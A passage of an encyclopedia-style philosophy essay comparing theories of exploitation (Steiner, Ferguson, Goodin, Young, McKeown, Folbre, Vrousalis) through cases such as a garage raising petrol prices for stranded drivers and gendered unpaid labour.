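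Ferguson thinks Steiner's theory has to become even broader to handle some fairly clear cases. In one, a woman lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and would take a job only if it paid more than $40,000. Someone steals the investment, so she needs work. An employer who usually pays $30,000 knows she has no better offer and pays her $20,000. This looks like exploitation, but we can't ask what he would have paid her without the theft, because she wouldn't have worked for him. Ferguson therefore compares her best option now with the best option she would have had without the theft. This gives the right answer in her case, but it means that almost every theft leads to exploitation, since the victim will nearly always enter some later bargain in a weaker position.

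Ferguson suggests two replies on Steiner's behalf. The first is that any theory that judges ownership by its history will imply that most property is unjustly held, so the problem isn't specific to exploitation. The second is that if we have good reasons to accept such a theory, perhaps we should conclude that exploitation is more common than we thought. Ferguson finds this unsatisfying, because looking after a neighbour's dog in return for a bottle of wine could then be exploitation, just as sweatshop labour is.

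Steiner could say that these cases differ in degree, as a gain of $25 differs from a gain of $15. That seems reasonable, but nobody can work out what dog-sitting would cost in a completely just world. As with the bus fare, the theory may be true of the exchange but useless for judging it.

### Bad luck that is nobody's doing

Steiner's theory may also be too narrow. In another of Ferguson's examples, a woman would never have sold a family heirloom for less than $10,000, but an arsonist burns down her house and she sells it for $100. On Steiner's theory, the buyer exploits her. If lightning had started the fire, nobody would have violated her rights, so on his theory there would apparently be no exploitation, even though she would be just as desperate and the buyer would make the same offer. The person in Vrousalis's pit raises the same difficulty, since nobody needs to have pushed her in.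 According to spiked, Steiner maintained against Vrousalis at the London debate that the causes of a person's destitution do matter.

Steiner's theory covers more bad luck than this suggests, because he thinks people have very extensive rights. He is a left-libertarian, which means he believes that people own themselves and that natural resources initially belong to everyone. On his view, anyone who takes land for himself owes other people its market value. As Ferguson explains, Steiner even counts inherited genes as natural resources, so people with valuable talents owe money to a fund for those with less valuable ones. If there is no such fund, someone who accepts a low wage because of an inherited disability may be the victim of an injustice.

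This still doesn't account for the case of the person in the pit, unless she has a right to be rescued. In the heirloom case, it implies that the buyer exploits the woman if and only if a just society would compensate people for lightning damage. Many people would condemn him without first considering that question.

Someone who shares this reaction can reject Steiner's requirement of a past injustice and still agree with him that exploiters need not know what they are doing. In their handbook chapter *Exploitation*, Ferguson and Steiner (2018) classify theories by two independent questions: whether unfairness depends on history, and whether it depends on intention.

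## The view that responding to another's weakness is enough

In Ferguson's example of the desperate employee, the employer knows that she has no other offers when he cuts her pay from $10 an hour to $5. Suppose instead that he knows nothing about her. Every few months he cuts each casual worker's pay slightly, stopping when that worker threatens to leave. She has nowhere to go and never threatens to leave, so she ends up on $5 while the others stay near $10. Steiner would ask whether she lost the main job because of an injustice. Ferguson would ask whether the employer should have realised that he was wronging her. On a third view, he exploits her because he profits from an unfair wage that her weakness has pushed down, whatever caused the weakness and whether or not he has noticed it.

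This view concerns transactional exploitation. Most of it comes from Allen Wood and Robert Goodin, although neither puts it quite this way.

### Playing on a weakness

Wood distinguishes the weakness an exploiter plays on from the thing he uses. Suppose a patriot discovers that an official in a puppet government installed by a foreign power is hiding a scandal, and blackmails him into helping to overthrow the government. The patriot plays on the official's fear of exposure and uses the official's position. Wood argues that exploiters need not be selfish, since the patriot may gain nothing and may even expect to die in the attempt. This conflicts with the usual requirement that an exploiter benefits, unless the success of his cause counts as a benefit to him.

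Wood doubts that an unequal exchange is exploitation if neither side is vulnerable. John Roemer described two men, Karl and Adam. Karl has less property than Adam but lends him some at interest, because Adam wants to work and consume more. Karl lives partly off Adam's labour, so on Roemer's technical definition the poorer man exploits the richer one. Wood answers that the two men simply have different preferences and have found an arrangement that suits both.

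Wood (2016), in *Unjust Exploitation*, describes exploitation as the use of a vulnerability for the exploiter's ends. An exploiter must therefore have ends, but wronging someone needn't be one of them. It is less clear whether the exploiter has to notice the vulnerability, since people do use things without noticing them. A cyclist might try several routes to work and settle on the fastest, which owes its speed to a row of warehouses that blocks the wind. She uses this shelter every morning, although she has never thought about it.

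Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, gives an example of someone unknowingly using another's weakness. A poor man has to sell an expensive coat to buy food. The buyer takes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and the poor man accepts because his need is urgent. Vrousalis thinks the buyer exploits him. But the buyer is not quite like the cyclist, who keeps to her route because the shelter makes it quick. The poor man's hunger explains why he accepted the offer, not why the buyer made it. The comparison would be closer if the buyer made low offers all over town and kept doing so because hungry people sometimes accept them.

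### A situation and a person

Goodin's 1987 essay distinguishes exploiting a situation from exploiting a person. A shop that orders extra umbrellas before a wet weekend exploits the situation. Using a feature of someone isn't always exploiting that person either. Vrousalis says that a footballer can exploit an opponent's weak dribbling without exploiting the opponent. Wood similarly says that a lurid film exploits the public's bad taste, but that it would be hyperbole to say it exploits the public. But Goodin thinks that someone who uses another person's honesty or blindness to steal from them does exploit the person.

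Goodin defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chess players expect each other to play for advantage, but Goodin thinks it is inappropriate to do this to people who cannot protect themselves, because we have a duty to protect the vulnerable. He says this duty holds whatever made them vulnerable, so it makes no difference whether a worker is desperate because of a past injustice or an ordinary recession. Likewise, the woman who sold her heirloom for $100 would have the same complaint whether she was the victim of a lightning strike or arson.

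According to Vrousalis, Goodin thinks that A is in a position to exploit B when three things are true:

- B lacks something she needs.
- She can get it only from A.
- A is free to withhold it.

Nothing on this list refers to what A knows or intends. Vrousalis would drop the last item, because he thinks people can be forced to exploit others.

Ferguson names Ruth Sample and Richard Arneson among the philosophers who think intention is too strong a requirement for exploitation. Their theories suggest why. Sample thinks exploiters fail to respect another person's value, for example by neglecting what that person needs for her wellbeing, and people seldom neglect each other on purpose. Arneson thinks wrongful exploitation involves an unfair division of the gains, which can happen without either party intending it.

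In *Exploitation and Disadvantage*, Ferguson points out an awkward consequence of Goodin's duty. If the stronger party must hold back however the weakness arose, people can take risks at that party's expense. A driver might set off across a moor with an almost empty tank because he knows the nearest garage is not allowed to charge him extra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise in which the garage may charge a reckless driver more, but only up to a point. That seems sensible, but it affects only which prices are fair, which is a separate matter from the garage's state of mind.

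### Two sellers

Suppose two garages near the moor deliver cans of petrol that cost them 6 each. One charges everybody 10. The other divides its territory into numbered zones and starts by charging 10 in each. Every week it raises the price in each zone by 5 until a rise reduces its profit there, then goes back to the previous price and keeps it.

In the village zone, 100 people a week buy petrol at 10, for a profit of 400. Only 40 buy it at 15, for a profit of 360, so the price goes back to 10. In the zone that contains the moor road, ten people a week order petrol, and all ten still buy it at 60, for a profit of 540. At 65, two of them decide to wait for a passing car and the profit falls to 472, so the price settles at 60. The owner looks only at zone numbers and takings, and doesn't know that these ten people are stranded.

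The second garage meets the responsiveness condition, which has two parts:

- B would have got better terms if she had been less vulnerable.
- The terms are as they are because that pays A.

A driver who had run out of petrol in the village would have paid 10, and the price on the moor rose to 60 because each increase was profitable. The first garage doesn't meet the condition. It sells more petrol when people break down, but it charges stranded customers the same as anyone else.

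The second part of the condition excludes prices that are high for some other reason. If another garage has to spend 30 on each delivery to the moor and charges 40 there, its stranded customers also pay more than people in the village. But the garage makes 4 on each can in both places, so it gains nothing extra from their being stranded.

A price can respond to buyers' vulnerability even when everyone is charged the same. A kiosk in an airport departure lounge may charge every passenger 8 for water, thirsty or not, because none of them can walk out to a supermarket. It would charge less if they could. In a case like this, we have to ask what terms the passengers would have got if they had been less vulnerable as a group.

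The condition handles some of the earlier cases well. Ferguson's bus fare stays at $5 however badly he needs to get to class, so the company doesn't take advantage of his need on a wet day. The fare might still be lower if commuters had other ways to travel. Both neighbouring slaveholders take as much work as they do because the people they hold cannot leave, so on this view both are exploiters, regardless of what the sincere one has read.

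### Manipulation without intent

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about manipulation. Michael Klenk argues that a person manipulates someone if he tries to get her to do something without caring whether his method shows her a reason to do it, even if he doesn't intend to deceive her or bypass her judgement. For example, a salesman might try different pitches and keep using one that works, without asking whether it informs his customers or just frightens them.

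The second garage's owner resembles this salesman. He keeps whatever price earns the most and doesn't ask why people pay it. Klenk's argument gives some reason to think the owner could treat his customers badly without planning to.

But the cases differ in what the person is indifferent to. The stranded driver has an excellent reason to buy petrol at 60, and the garage owner has hidden nothing from her. If he is indifferent to something he ought to care about, it is whether the price is fair to her, not whether she has a good reason to pay it.

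Indifference is also a state of mind, though a much less demanding one than intention. The owner could care a great deal about his customers and still meet the responsiveness condition, because nothing in his figures gave him cause to worry. If he had cause to worry and ignored it, Ferguson's clause on culpable ignorance would probably cover him anyway. The responsiveness condition therefore requires even less than Klenk's account does, so its defenders can't rely on Klenk's argument alone.

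### Nearly every price responds to need

A hungry person who has left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would. Arneson uses a case like this against theories that make vulnerability central, because selling her the sandwich doesn't seem wrong. Vrousalis draws a similar objection from Arneson, in which rich surgeons and gardeners profit from the poor condition of other people's livers and patios. Even Steiner's auction buyer, Red, bids no more than he has to, so he pays less when the seller has fewer bidders to choose from.

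One reply is that competition makes a particular buyer's desperation irrelevant to what she pays. With a dozen garages near the moor, a stranded driver quoted 60 would ring another. Wertheimer's test of a fair price is what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's situation. Locke likewise objected to the overpriced anchor but not to expensive corn in a hungry port. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his reasons was that if the corn were sold cheaply, speculators would buy it and resell it without helping the hungry.

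This reply doesn't go far enough, because a whole group can be weak at once. Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Sample criticises Wertheimer's test as conservative. Vrousalis imagines a society with very many women and few men, in which women work long hours raising babies for pay and men earn high salaries for very little work. Anyone may compete for any job, and every market clears. He thinks the men exploit the women even though everyone is paying the competitive price.

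A better reply is that responsiveness was meant to replace only the mental-state condition, so the terms must still be unfair. The sandwich seller responds to his customer's hunger, but he does nothing wrong if he charges a fair price, and the same is true of the surgeon. Wood, who doesn't build unfairness into his definition, also thinks it is a mistake to call every market exchange exploitative. But this reply requires a theory of fair prices, and the ones we have looked at all face serious objections.

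### Fish that keep their customers waiting

Plants and parasites respond to weakness too. The condition excludes most parasites because it concerns the terms of an exchange, and a tapeworm, like a thief, gives nothing in return. But some animals do trade. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, tend to give priority to visitors that could go to another cleaner. They keep local fish waiting, since those have nowhere else to go. The local fish would get better service if they had a choice, and the wrasse behave this way because it benefits them. The wrasse meet the condition about as well as the second garage does, yet nobody thinks they wrong the fish they keep waiting.

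A defender of the view can say that the wrasse exploit their customers only in the neutral sense, because wrasse can't consider what they owe to others and so can't wrong anyone. The garage owner is able to consider what he owes to others. If someone showed him a map of the moor, he would understand why his price was unfair, and he could lower it.

This seems right, but it adds the requirement that the exploiter be the kind of thing that could act on a reason to take less, even if it hasn't noticed the reason. This requirement is weaker than Ferguson's condition because it concerns what the exploiter is capable of, not what it believes or ought to believe when making the deal. It also means that meeting the responsiveness condition, as some learning algorithms do, isn't enough for wrongful exploitation.

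### A mechanism or a wrong

Even someone who accepts all this might object that responsiveness explains how a price came about but not what is wrong with it. Wood would partly agree, since he denies that exploitation is wrong by definition. Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) also denies this, and adds that familiar moral rules against harming, coercing or using people cannot fully explain why exploitation is wrong when it is. Wood discusses the film *The Sting*, in which con men exploit a gangster's greed and arrogance. He thinks that this exploitation is also an evil, but that the poetic justice of ruining such a man outweighs it.

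The shame and degradation that Wood associates with exploitation need not occur together in the case of the second garage. The owner has nothing to be ashamed of until he finds out what he has been doing. The driver may well feel degraded when she learns that the garage raised its price until people in her position began to give up, although she would probably feel worse if someone had looked at her and named a price.

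Other philosophers who reject an intention condition disagree about what the wrong is. Goodin thinks it is a failure to protect the vulnerable. Sample (2016), in *Exploitation and Consequentialism*, rejects Goodin's account and also finds Arneson's "ultimately inadequate". Snyder (2024), in *Exploitation without Fairness*, argues that our connections with particular people and institutions give us duties to help others and to promote just institutions, and that exploiters put their own benefit ahead of these duties. It is hard to accuse the garage owner of this while he does not know that anyone on the moor needs help.

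The best reply is probably that the unfair price makes the transaction wrong, while responsiveness makes the wrong a case of exploitation. Suppose another garage charges a stranded driver 60 because of a misprint in its price list. She overpays by as much as the second garage's customers do and has as good a claim to a refund. But the misprint could have cost anyone the same amount, whereas the second garage overcharges people because they are stranded, and will keep doing so as long as they have no other way to get petrol. This difference doesn't depend on what either owner knows. It is harder to say whether it is a further wrong to the second garage's customer or only a reason to worry about future customers.

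## Young: exploitation as a form of group oppression

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a structural theory in which exploitation happens between whole groups of people, and nobody needs to have set the terms. The garage case, by contrast, involves one seller dealing with one stranded driver, however little the owner knows about his customers.

Young's theory comes from a chapter of her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, reprinted as *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014). People traditionally used the word "oppression" for the tyranny of a ruling group, as in South Africa under apartheid. The left-wing movements of the 1960s and 1970s also used it for disadvantages that come from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society. Young defends this wider use, but she doubts that all the groups these movements spoke for suffer from the same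 thing. She distinguishes five forms of oppression, and counts a group as oppressed if it suffers from at least one of them:

- Exploitation: other people benefit from the group's work at its expense.
- Marginalization: the economy cannot or will not use the group's members, such as older workers who lose their jobs and can't find new ones.
- Powerlessness: they take orders, rarely give any, and have little chance to use their own judgement at work.
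- Cultural imperialism: a dominant group treats its own experience as normal and everyone else's as deviant.
- Violence: they live with the threat of attack because of the group they belong to.

### From class to gender and race

Young starts with Marx's question of how one class can grow rich from the work of another under capitalism, where workers sign contracts freely and no law makes them work for a particular employer. Under feudalism, it was obvious who was working for whom, because a lord had a legal right to part of what his peasants grew. Marx answered that workers produce more value than they receive in wages. Young takes no side in the economic dispute about this answer and uses a more general idea from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson. On his view, a worker spends her day using her abilities under someone else's control and for someone else's benefit. She loses more than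 her employer gains, because she also loses control over her own activity and some of her self-respect.

Young concludes that exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one social group's labour to the benefit of another. Social rules sustain this transfer by determining what counts as work, who does it for whom, how it is paid and who gets the product. Unequal wealth is therefore a result of exploitation rather than exploitation itself. Young thinks the inequality would return if a government divided all wealth equally but left these rules unchanged.

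This definition is not limited to class. Young argues that men's freedom and status depend on work that women do for them, and she draws on the sociologist Christine Delphy's account of marriage. According to Delphy, housework is exploitative because a wife does it for someone she depends on and gets nothing comparable in return, not because of the chores themselves. Young adds that in most of the world's farming systems, men take to market the goods that women have produced and often keep all the income.

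Women also give men emotional support and sexual satisfaction, and as a group they get relatively little of either in return. Paid jobs can involve a similar transfer. Waitresses, nurses and clerical workers spend much of their time comforting people or easing tensions, and employers often don't notice this work or pay properly for it.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains that Young calls this transfer exploitation because it often goes unnoticed, unacknowledged and unreciprocated. Only the lack of reciprocity seems essential. A husband who noticed all of his wife's work and thanked her for it would still be getting it for nothing. His awareness might make him more blameworthy, but it wouldn't change the direction of the transfer.

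For race, Young suggests the category of menial labour, which originally meant the work of servants. Wherever there is racism, she thinks, people assume that members of the oppressed group ought to serve members of the privileged one. Few Americans now keep servants, but porters and chambermaids still serve guests at good hotels, and there is strong cultural pressure to fill such jobs with Black and Latino workers. Menial work also includes helping people who get the credit, as labourers on a building site help electricians and carpenters.

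Young offers this category only provisionally, and it is less convincing than her account of gender. A hotel guest pays for the service, and Young doesn't show that he pays too little. Her complaint is partly that being served raises his status, and that race affects who serves and who is served. If hotels hired without regard to race and paid well, guests might enjoy the service just as much, but the service would no longer be a transfer from one racial group to another.

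### Oppression without an oppressor

Young writes that an oppressed group "need not have a correlate oppressing group". She acknowledges that some people harm members of oppressed groups on purpose, and mentions rape, racist beatings and employers who lock out their workers. But most people who sustain oppression are just doing their jobs or living their lives. Removing a few bad rulers would not end it, because its causes include habits and assumptions that well-meaning people share.

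*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) illustrates this with the case of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Flats near the suburban shopping centre where she works are scarce and expensive, so she spends her savings on a deposit for a car so that she can live further away. After two months she finds a small flat, but the landlord, like most there, wants three months' rent in advance. She can't pay it, and she may become homeless. Nobody has treated her especially badly, and one letting agent even went out of his way to help.

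A structure, in Young's sense, consists of social positions and the relations between them, which give people in some positions far fewer options than people in others. Rules, resources and the physical results of past decisions help to create these limits. Sandy's choices, for example, depend on where planners put the roads and railway lines. But structures exist only in what people do. Many families move to the suburbs because they think life is better there, and this brings good schools and shops to the suburbs while draining money from parts of the city. The belief then becomes truer and more people act on it, though none of them intends to leave Sandy without a home.

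Young considers Sandy's situation an injustice, but it is exploitation only if somebody benefits from her labour. A couple with a new baby may be a better example. Suppose he earns 40,000 a year, she earns 30,000, and one of them has to work half-time. They would lose 20,000 if he did and 15,000 if she did, so she does. She looks after the baby and the house, and comes to depend on his income, while his career carries on as before. Many couples make the same calculation. Employers learn to expect it and promote men instead, so the next couple starts out with a similar gap in pay. The husband benefits from his wife's unpaid work, although he only wanted to pay the mortgage.

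### Exploiters and beneficiaries

It isn't obvious that this husband is an exploiter. Young says that for every oppressed group, another group is privileged in relation to it, and that some groups benefit from the oppression of others and so have an interest in its continuing. With class, somebody usually fits the word "exploiter", because the owner of a business takes the profit. It is harder to find such a person with gender.

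Men as a group could be called the exploiter, but only in the sense that they are the ones who gain. Young distinguishes social groups from associations such as companies and unions, which people set up with rules and offices. As a social group, men have no procedure for deciding anything together, so they can't intend anything together.

Individual men can gain through no action of their own. The feminist economist Nancy Folbre (2019), in *Hierarchy and Exploitation*, points out that the threat of violence from some husbands makes women more grateful to, and more dependent on, men who are not violent. A gentle husband may therefore get a better bargain at home because of other men's violence, even if he hates it. He resembles Red, the innocent buyer in Steiner's auction. Steiner would call Red an exploiter, whereas Young can describe the injustice without deciding whether the husband is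 one. Her theory probably requires beneficiaries but not exploiters, on the best reading. She addresses what beneficiaries ought to do about the injustice in a separate account of responsibility.

### Maids and nannies

The International Labour Organization counted 52.6 million domestic workers in 2010, about 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. Many are women who have left poor countries to clean houses and look after children in rich ones. In *Global Structural Exploitation*, Maeve McKeown (2016) argues that existing theories explain their situation badly. Asking whether each employer treats his maid unfairly wouldn't tell us why millions of women are making the same journey.

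Marx's technical definition has a different problem. It counts a worker as exploited only if she produces surplus value, roughly the value left over for the owner after he has paid her wages. Even if two maids clean identical houses for identical pay, this definition counts the one who works for an agency as exploited, because she produces a surplus for the agency, but not the one whom a family hires directly, because the family only uses her services.

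McKeown defines structural exploitation as the forced transfer of productive powers from groups that society treats as inferior to the advantage of groups that it treats as superior. This definition covers both maids. It keeps most of Young's theory, with a few changes. Young often describes what is transferred as people's "energies", which McKeown finds too vague. McKeown instead uses "productive powers", a term from Macpherson that includes a person's capacity to work and her capacity to develop as an independent person. A live-in nanny who works late every evening gives up her labour and also the time in which she might have studied or looked for something better.

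McKeown also makes force an explicit part of the definition. Following the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, she locates this force in the whole range of options open to people, not in any particular person. A man who takes a job at the only factory in town because he can't afford to move makes a sensible choice, but he had no say in what his options were. The definition doesn't name particular groups, so it can apply to caste in India as well as to race in the United States.

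She doesn't claim that this is the only kind of exploitation. She suggests that exploitation is a family resemblance concept, meaning that its cases overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. If so, Ferguson's account of a deal between two people and McKeown's account of the global market in domestic work could both be right.

### Where oppression ends and exploitation begins

Marxists have often drawn a sharper line than Young does between oppression and exploitation. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright held that an exploiter needs the other person's effort, while someone who only oppresses benefits from keeping that person away from something valuable. Settlers who only want land would be better off if the people living on it disappeared, but a mine owner who relies on those people's labour would not. The abstract of *Unfair advantage and exploitation* (2020) breaks Wright's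 account of exploitation into three parts: some people's welfare depends on others' deprivation, the deprived lack control over productive resources, and the better-off gain by appropriating their labour.

Folbre (2020), in *Manifold exploitations*, argues that traditional Marxists overstate this distinction. For her, exploitation is economic advantage from unfair bargaining power, and it can be based on gender, race or citizenship as well as class. A group can depend on another's effort without directly controlling its work, as when everyone relies on a new generation raised mostly by women.

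Her argument depends on what each side could get without the other. Suppose two groups produce 100 together, but on their own one would have 40 and the other 10. If they split the extra 50 equally, they end up with 65 and 35. Now suppose the weaker group would also have 40 on its own if the law didn't stop its members from owning land. Without that law, the extra would be 20, and splitting it equally would give each group 50. The law therefore reduces the weaker group's share by 15, even though the negotiators may have been polite. Folbre says that choices by people with "no evil intent" can lead to exploitative outcomes.

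Until the later nineteenth century, English and American common law gave a husband a claim to his wife's labour and wages, and required him only to provide for her basic needs. Folbre compares him to a capitalist, because both had a legal right to whatever was left over. She keeps a version of Wright's distinction, since theft, murder and genocide can enrich people without counting as exploitation.

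Chibber and Veneziani (2022), in *The Different Facets of Injustice*, welcome Folbre's approach as an addition to Marxist theory but reject it as a replacement, because they think it leaves us with fewer useful concepts. They have a point, since only people whose labour others need can go on strike, and a definition that also covers people who are merely shut out makes this difference easier to miss. But Folbre can reply that Wright's line between these two groups doesn't separate class from gender, because a husband who relies on his wife's housework needs her effort as much as an employer needs his workers'.

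### Measuring the transfer

McKeown criticises Young for giving no way to measure "energies". In principle, a Marxist can count the hours a worker puts in beyond those needed to pay for her own keep, but nobody knows how to measure the effort of soothing an angry customer. McKeown admits that her own definition has the same weakness, though she thinks productive powers are at least more specific.

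Time-use surveys can measure some of the transfer. Folbre (2023), in *The Crisis of Capitalism, the Noun*, cites the American Time Use Survey, conducted every year since 2003, in which unpaid work consistently takes up about half of all working time in the United States. Surveys in many countries also show systematic differences between women's and men's total hours of paid and unpaid work, which Folbre takes as evidence that men often benefit from women's longer working days.

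The surveys alone can't show who benefits. If a mother spends ten more hours a week on childcare than the father does, the child benefits first. We can say that the father benefits too only if we assume that some of those hours were his to do. That seems fair when they are both the child's parents and have equally long paid jobs, but it is a judgement about fairness that a time diary can't record. Marxist feminists tend to think that employers benefit most, because they can pay less when someone at home looks after their workers for free. Folbre answers that men still do less of this unpaid work than women. Both could be right, since an hour of housework can save an employer money while also sparing a husband some work.

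### Men who lose and women who gain

A widower who raises three children alone gets no unpaid work from a wife, and he may lose promotions because his boss assumes he has a wife at home. A wealthy woman may have a career because a migrant nanny looks after her children for low pay. It would be strange to call the widower a beneficiary of gender exploitation and the wealthy woman only a victim of it.

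Young accepts that groups cut across one another, so the same person can be privileged in one respect and oppressed in another. Professionals may work for the profit of capitalists while benefiting from the exploitation of cleaners and clerks. Folbre similarly compares people who are alike in other ways, and says that belonging to a disadvantaged group makes a person worse off than she would otherwise be. This accounts for the wealthy woman, who gains from her class and perhaps her race but might have gained more as a man. It doesn't fully account for the widower, because some of the rules that usually favour men make his life harder. The claim that men benefit is best understood as a generalisation, which doesn't establish that any particular man benefits.

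Scholars disagree about whether low wages for Black and Latino workers benefit white people generally or only employers, and Young doesn't take a side. If only employers benefit, the victims belong to particular racial groups but the beneficiaries are a class, which doesn't quite match her account of one group gaining from another.

### An unjust division of labour

A sceptic could accept that women do too much unpaid work and that racism pushes people into bad jobs, and still ask why we should call this exploitation. Perhaps "unjust division of labour" is an adequate description, and it doesn't suggest that anyone has taken advantage of anyone else.

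But the two phrases don't mean the same thing. If a country bars an ethnic minority from all paid work and supports its members on a small pension, it divides labour unjustly, but nobody lives off their work. Young would call this marginalization. She uses "exploitation" for cases where one group's advantages depend on another group's labour. This dependence also suggests that the group that benefits is likely to resist change. The farmer who keeps the income from his wife's crops will lose money if she starts selling them herself, whatever he thinks of the arrangement.

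## Vrousalis: exploitation as enrichment through domination

The farmer who keeps the income from his wife's crops gains from her work and also has power over her. Young defines exploitation by the gain. Nicholas Vrousalis gives the power equal weight, defining exploitation as "domination for self-enrichment". His theory therefore always requires an exploiter, a person or group that dominates someone and profits from it, whereas Young's requires only a group that benefits. Vrousalis starts with transactional exploitation and then extends the theory to structures.

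Vrousalis developed the theory in an argument with other Marxists. In the late 1970s the philosopher G. A. Cohen inspired a movement called analytical Marxism, which applied the methods of analytic philosophy and social science to Marx. Schaff (2025), reviewing Vrousalis's book, writes that the movement started from Marx's concept of exploitation and calls the book "a fresh take" on it. Cohen and John Roemer came to see exploitation mainly as a result of unjust property distribution, and Roemer concluded that Marxists should focus on that distribution instead. Vrousalis replies that exploitation can persist even when the distribution of property is perfectly just.

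### Ant and Grasshopper

Vrousalis's 2013 article adapts the fable in which Ant works all summer while Grasshopper sings. When winter comes, Grasshopper has no shelter. Ant can provide it at no cost to himself, and he has three options, which leave the two of them with these levels of wellbeing:

- Do nothing: Ant 10, Grasshopper 1.
- Offer shelter in return for a sweatshop contract: Ant 12, Grasshopper 2.
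- Offer shelter for nothing: Ant 10, Grasshopper 3.

Vrousalis leaves open whether Ant has to help. But if Ant does help, Vrousalis thinks the contract is morally worse than free shelter, because it exploits Grasshopper. Cohen and Roemer can't easily explain this, because they held that an inequality is just if it reflects people's own choices or faults, and Grasshopper has only himself to blame. The philosopher Richard Arneson accepts what their view implies. In his version, Ant sells Grasshopper food at a very high price, and Arneson finds nothing wrong with it.

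The fable is a good objection to judging a deal only by how the parties became rich or poor, but a weaker one to judging it by its terms. Locke condemned the price of the anchor without asking whether the captain had lost his old one through carelessness, and he could condemn Ant's contract in the same way. Vrousalis goes further and says that there can be "fair exploitings", which conflicts with the usual definition of exploitation as taking unfair advantage.

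### How the definition changed

Under Vrousalis's 2013 definition, A exploits B when they are in a systematic relationship, A "instrumentalizes" B's vulnerability, and A extracts a net benefit from B by doing so. To instrumentalize a vulnerability is to use it as a means, or to play on it. The vulnerability must also give A power over B. Villagers who live under a volcano are vulnerable, but that alone gives nobody power over them. Much the same is true of a person in a pit until someone arrives with a rope and she depends on him to throw it.

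Economic exploitation is a narrower idea. B's vulnerability has to come from who owns what, as when A owns the only well B can get water from. The benefit to A has to be B's labour or its products.

In the same article, Vrousalis says that A dominates B if he takes advantage of his power over her in a disrespectful way. His test of disrespect is roughly whether A could give his reasons in an open discussion without anyone having cause to feel ashamed. An employer who had to say "I offered you so little because you were starving" would fail it. Vrousalis argues that anyone who enriches himself by playing on another person's economic weakness takes advantage of his power over her, and does so disrespectfully. It follows that economic exploiters always dominate the people they exploit. He admits that he can't prove the claim about disrespect and supports it with examples, including *Oliver Twist*.

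In the 2019 article, Vrousalis instead says that A dominates B when he gets her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants. A highwayman does this when his victim hands over her money because of his gun. A doctor also has power over a patient, but the patient normally takes her medicine because it will do her good. If what B does also enriches A, he exploits her. Vrousalis calls exploitation a "dividend of servitude" because the powerful turn vulnerable people into servants and benefit from their service.

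He also says more exactly what that benefit has to be. Let L<sup>G</sup> be the labour a person gives in production and L<sup>R</sup> the labour that went into the goods she consumes. A exploits B economically only if

L<sup>R</sup><sub>A</sub> > L<sup>G</sup><sub>A</sub> and L<sup>R</sup><sub>B</sub> < L<sup>G</sup><sub>B</sub>.

Suppose a cook works 40 hours a week and her wages buy goods that took 25 hours to make, while her employer works 10 hours and consumes goods that took 50. This unequal exchange of labour is necessary for economic exploitation but not sufficient, because people may freely give away what they make. Domination isn't sufficient either. A slaveholder dominates all his slaves, but on this definition he exploits only those who produce more than they need to stay alive.

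The labour condition can give odd results. Vrousalis imagines a lecherous billionaire who offers a woman on an average wage $1 million to sleep with him. An hour of average American labour produces about $70, so the money represents roughly 14,000 hours of work, and Vrousalis assumes that the sex counts as 8 hours. The net flow of labour is therefore from the billionaire to the woman, so by this measure he doesn't exploit her, though he may dominate her. Vrousalis adds that the answer could change if the 14,000 hours were other people's work and not the billionaire's to give, but most people who object to the offer probably aren't thinking about where he got the money.

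The book that followed, *Exploitation as Domination* (2022), gives control a larger role. According to Lillian Cicerchia's (2023) review, Vrousalis now treats exploitation as unilateral control over another person's purposive activity, from which the exploiter benefits. His test is the Non-Servitude Proviso, which holds that nobody should have such control over anyone else. This gives him an answer to the problem that innocent beneficiaries posed for Young's theory. Workers in rich countries sometimes benefit from the low pay of workers in poor ones, but they don't control those workers' labour, so Vrousalis denies that they necessarily exploit those workers. The husband who gets a better bargain at home because other men are violent would likewise be an exploiter only if he controlled his wife's work.

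### Whether a fair price can exploit

Suppose the man who finds B in the pit asks for 20 euros, a fair price for his time and the use of his rope, but will leave her there if she refuses to pay. On Ferguson's definition he doesn't exploit her, because exploitation requires an unfair gain. That seems right, even if we think badly of him. The case also looks like a counterexample to Vrousalis's account, since B pays only because the rescuer has power over her.

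Vrousalis can avoid this problem by appealing to the labour condition. If the 20 euros represent no more work than the rescuer did, he has received no unreciprocated service from her. He then dominates her without exploiting her, which is a reasonable description of a man who charges a fair price and threatens to abandon her.

On this theory, a transaction at a fair price can be exploitative only if we measure fairness by something other than labour. In one of Vrousalis's examples, two neighbours, A and B, can each live decently off their land without working. A's land is much more productive than B's when somebody works it, so he offers her a job there. She accepts and ends up somewhat better off, while he lives far better than she does without working. Vrousalis thinks, as Roemer does, that A exploits B, even though nobody has stolen anything and she doesn't need the job. He concludes that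 capitalism could be exploitative even if everyone received a basic income large enough to live on.

In *Interpersonal and Structural Exploitation*, Tamara Jugov regards this breadth as the theory's main advantage. She argues that rival theories explain only the exploitation of one person by another or only the exploitation of workers under capitalism with a good welfare state, and that the domination account is the best available explanation of both.

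The neighbours are a difficult case for the theory, though. B can refuse the job and live comfortably, so it is hard to see what power A has over her. Vrousalis argues elsewhere that people can be exploited without being in need. He imagines that Mark Zuckerberg knows a secret of Bill Gates's and will keep it only if Gates mows his lawn for a year. Gates is rich, but Zuckerberg can still make a servant of him. That example is plausible because Zuckerberg can do something Gates dreads, whereas A can only withdraw an offer that B doesn't need.

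### What the exploiter must have in mind

Vrousalis wrote in 2013 that "one can unintentionally, or unknowingly, instrumentalize another's vulnerability". His example is the coat buyer who didn't know that the seller was hungry. Vrousalis also supposes that the seller wrongly thinks the buyer is the needier of the two, and accepts the low price for that reason. Both might then reasonably but wrongly believe that the seller is the exploiter.

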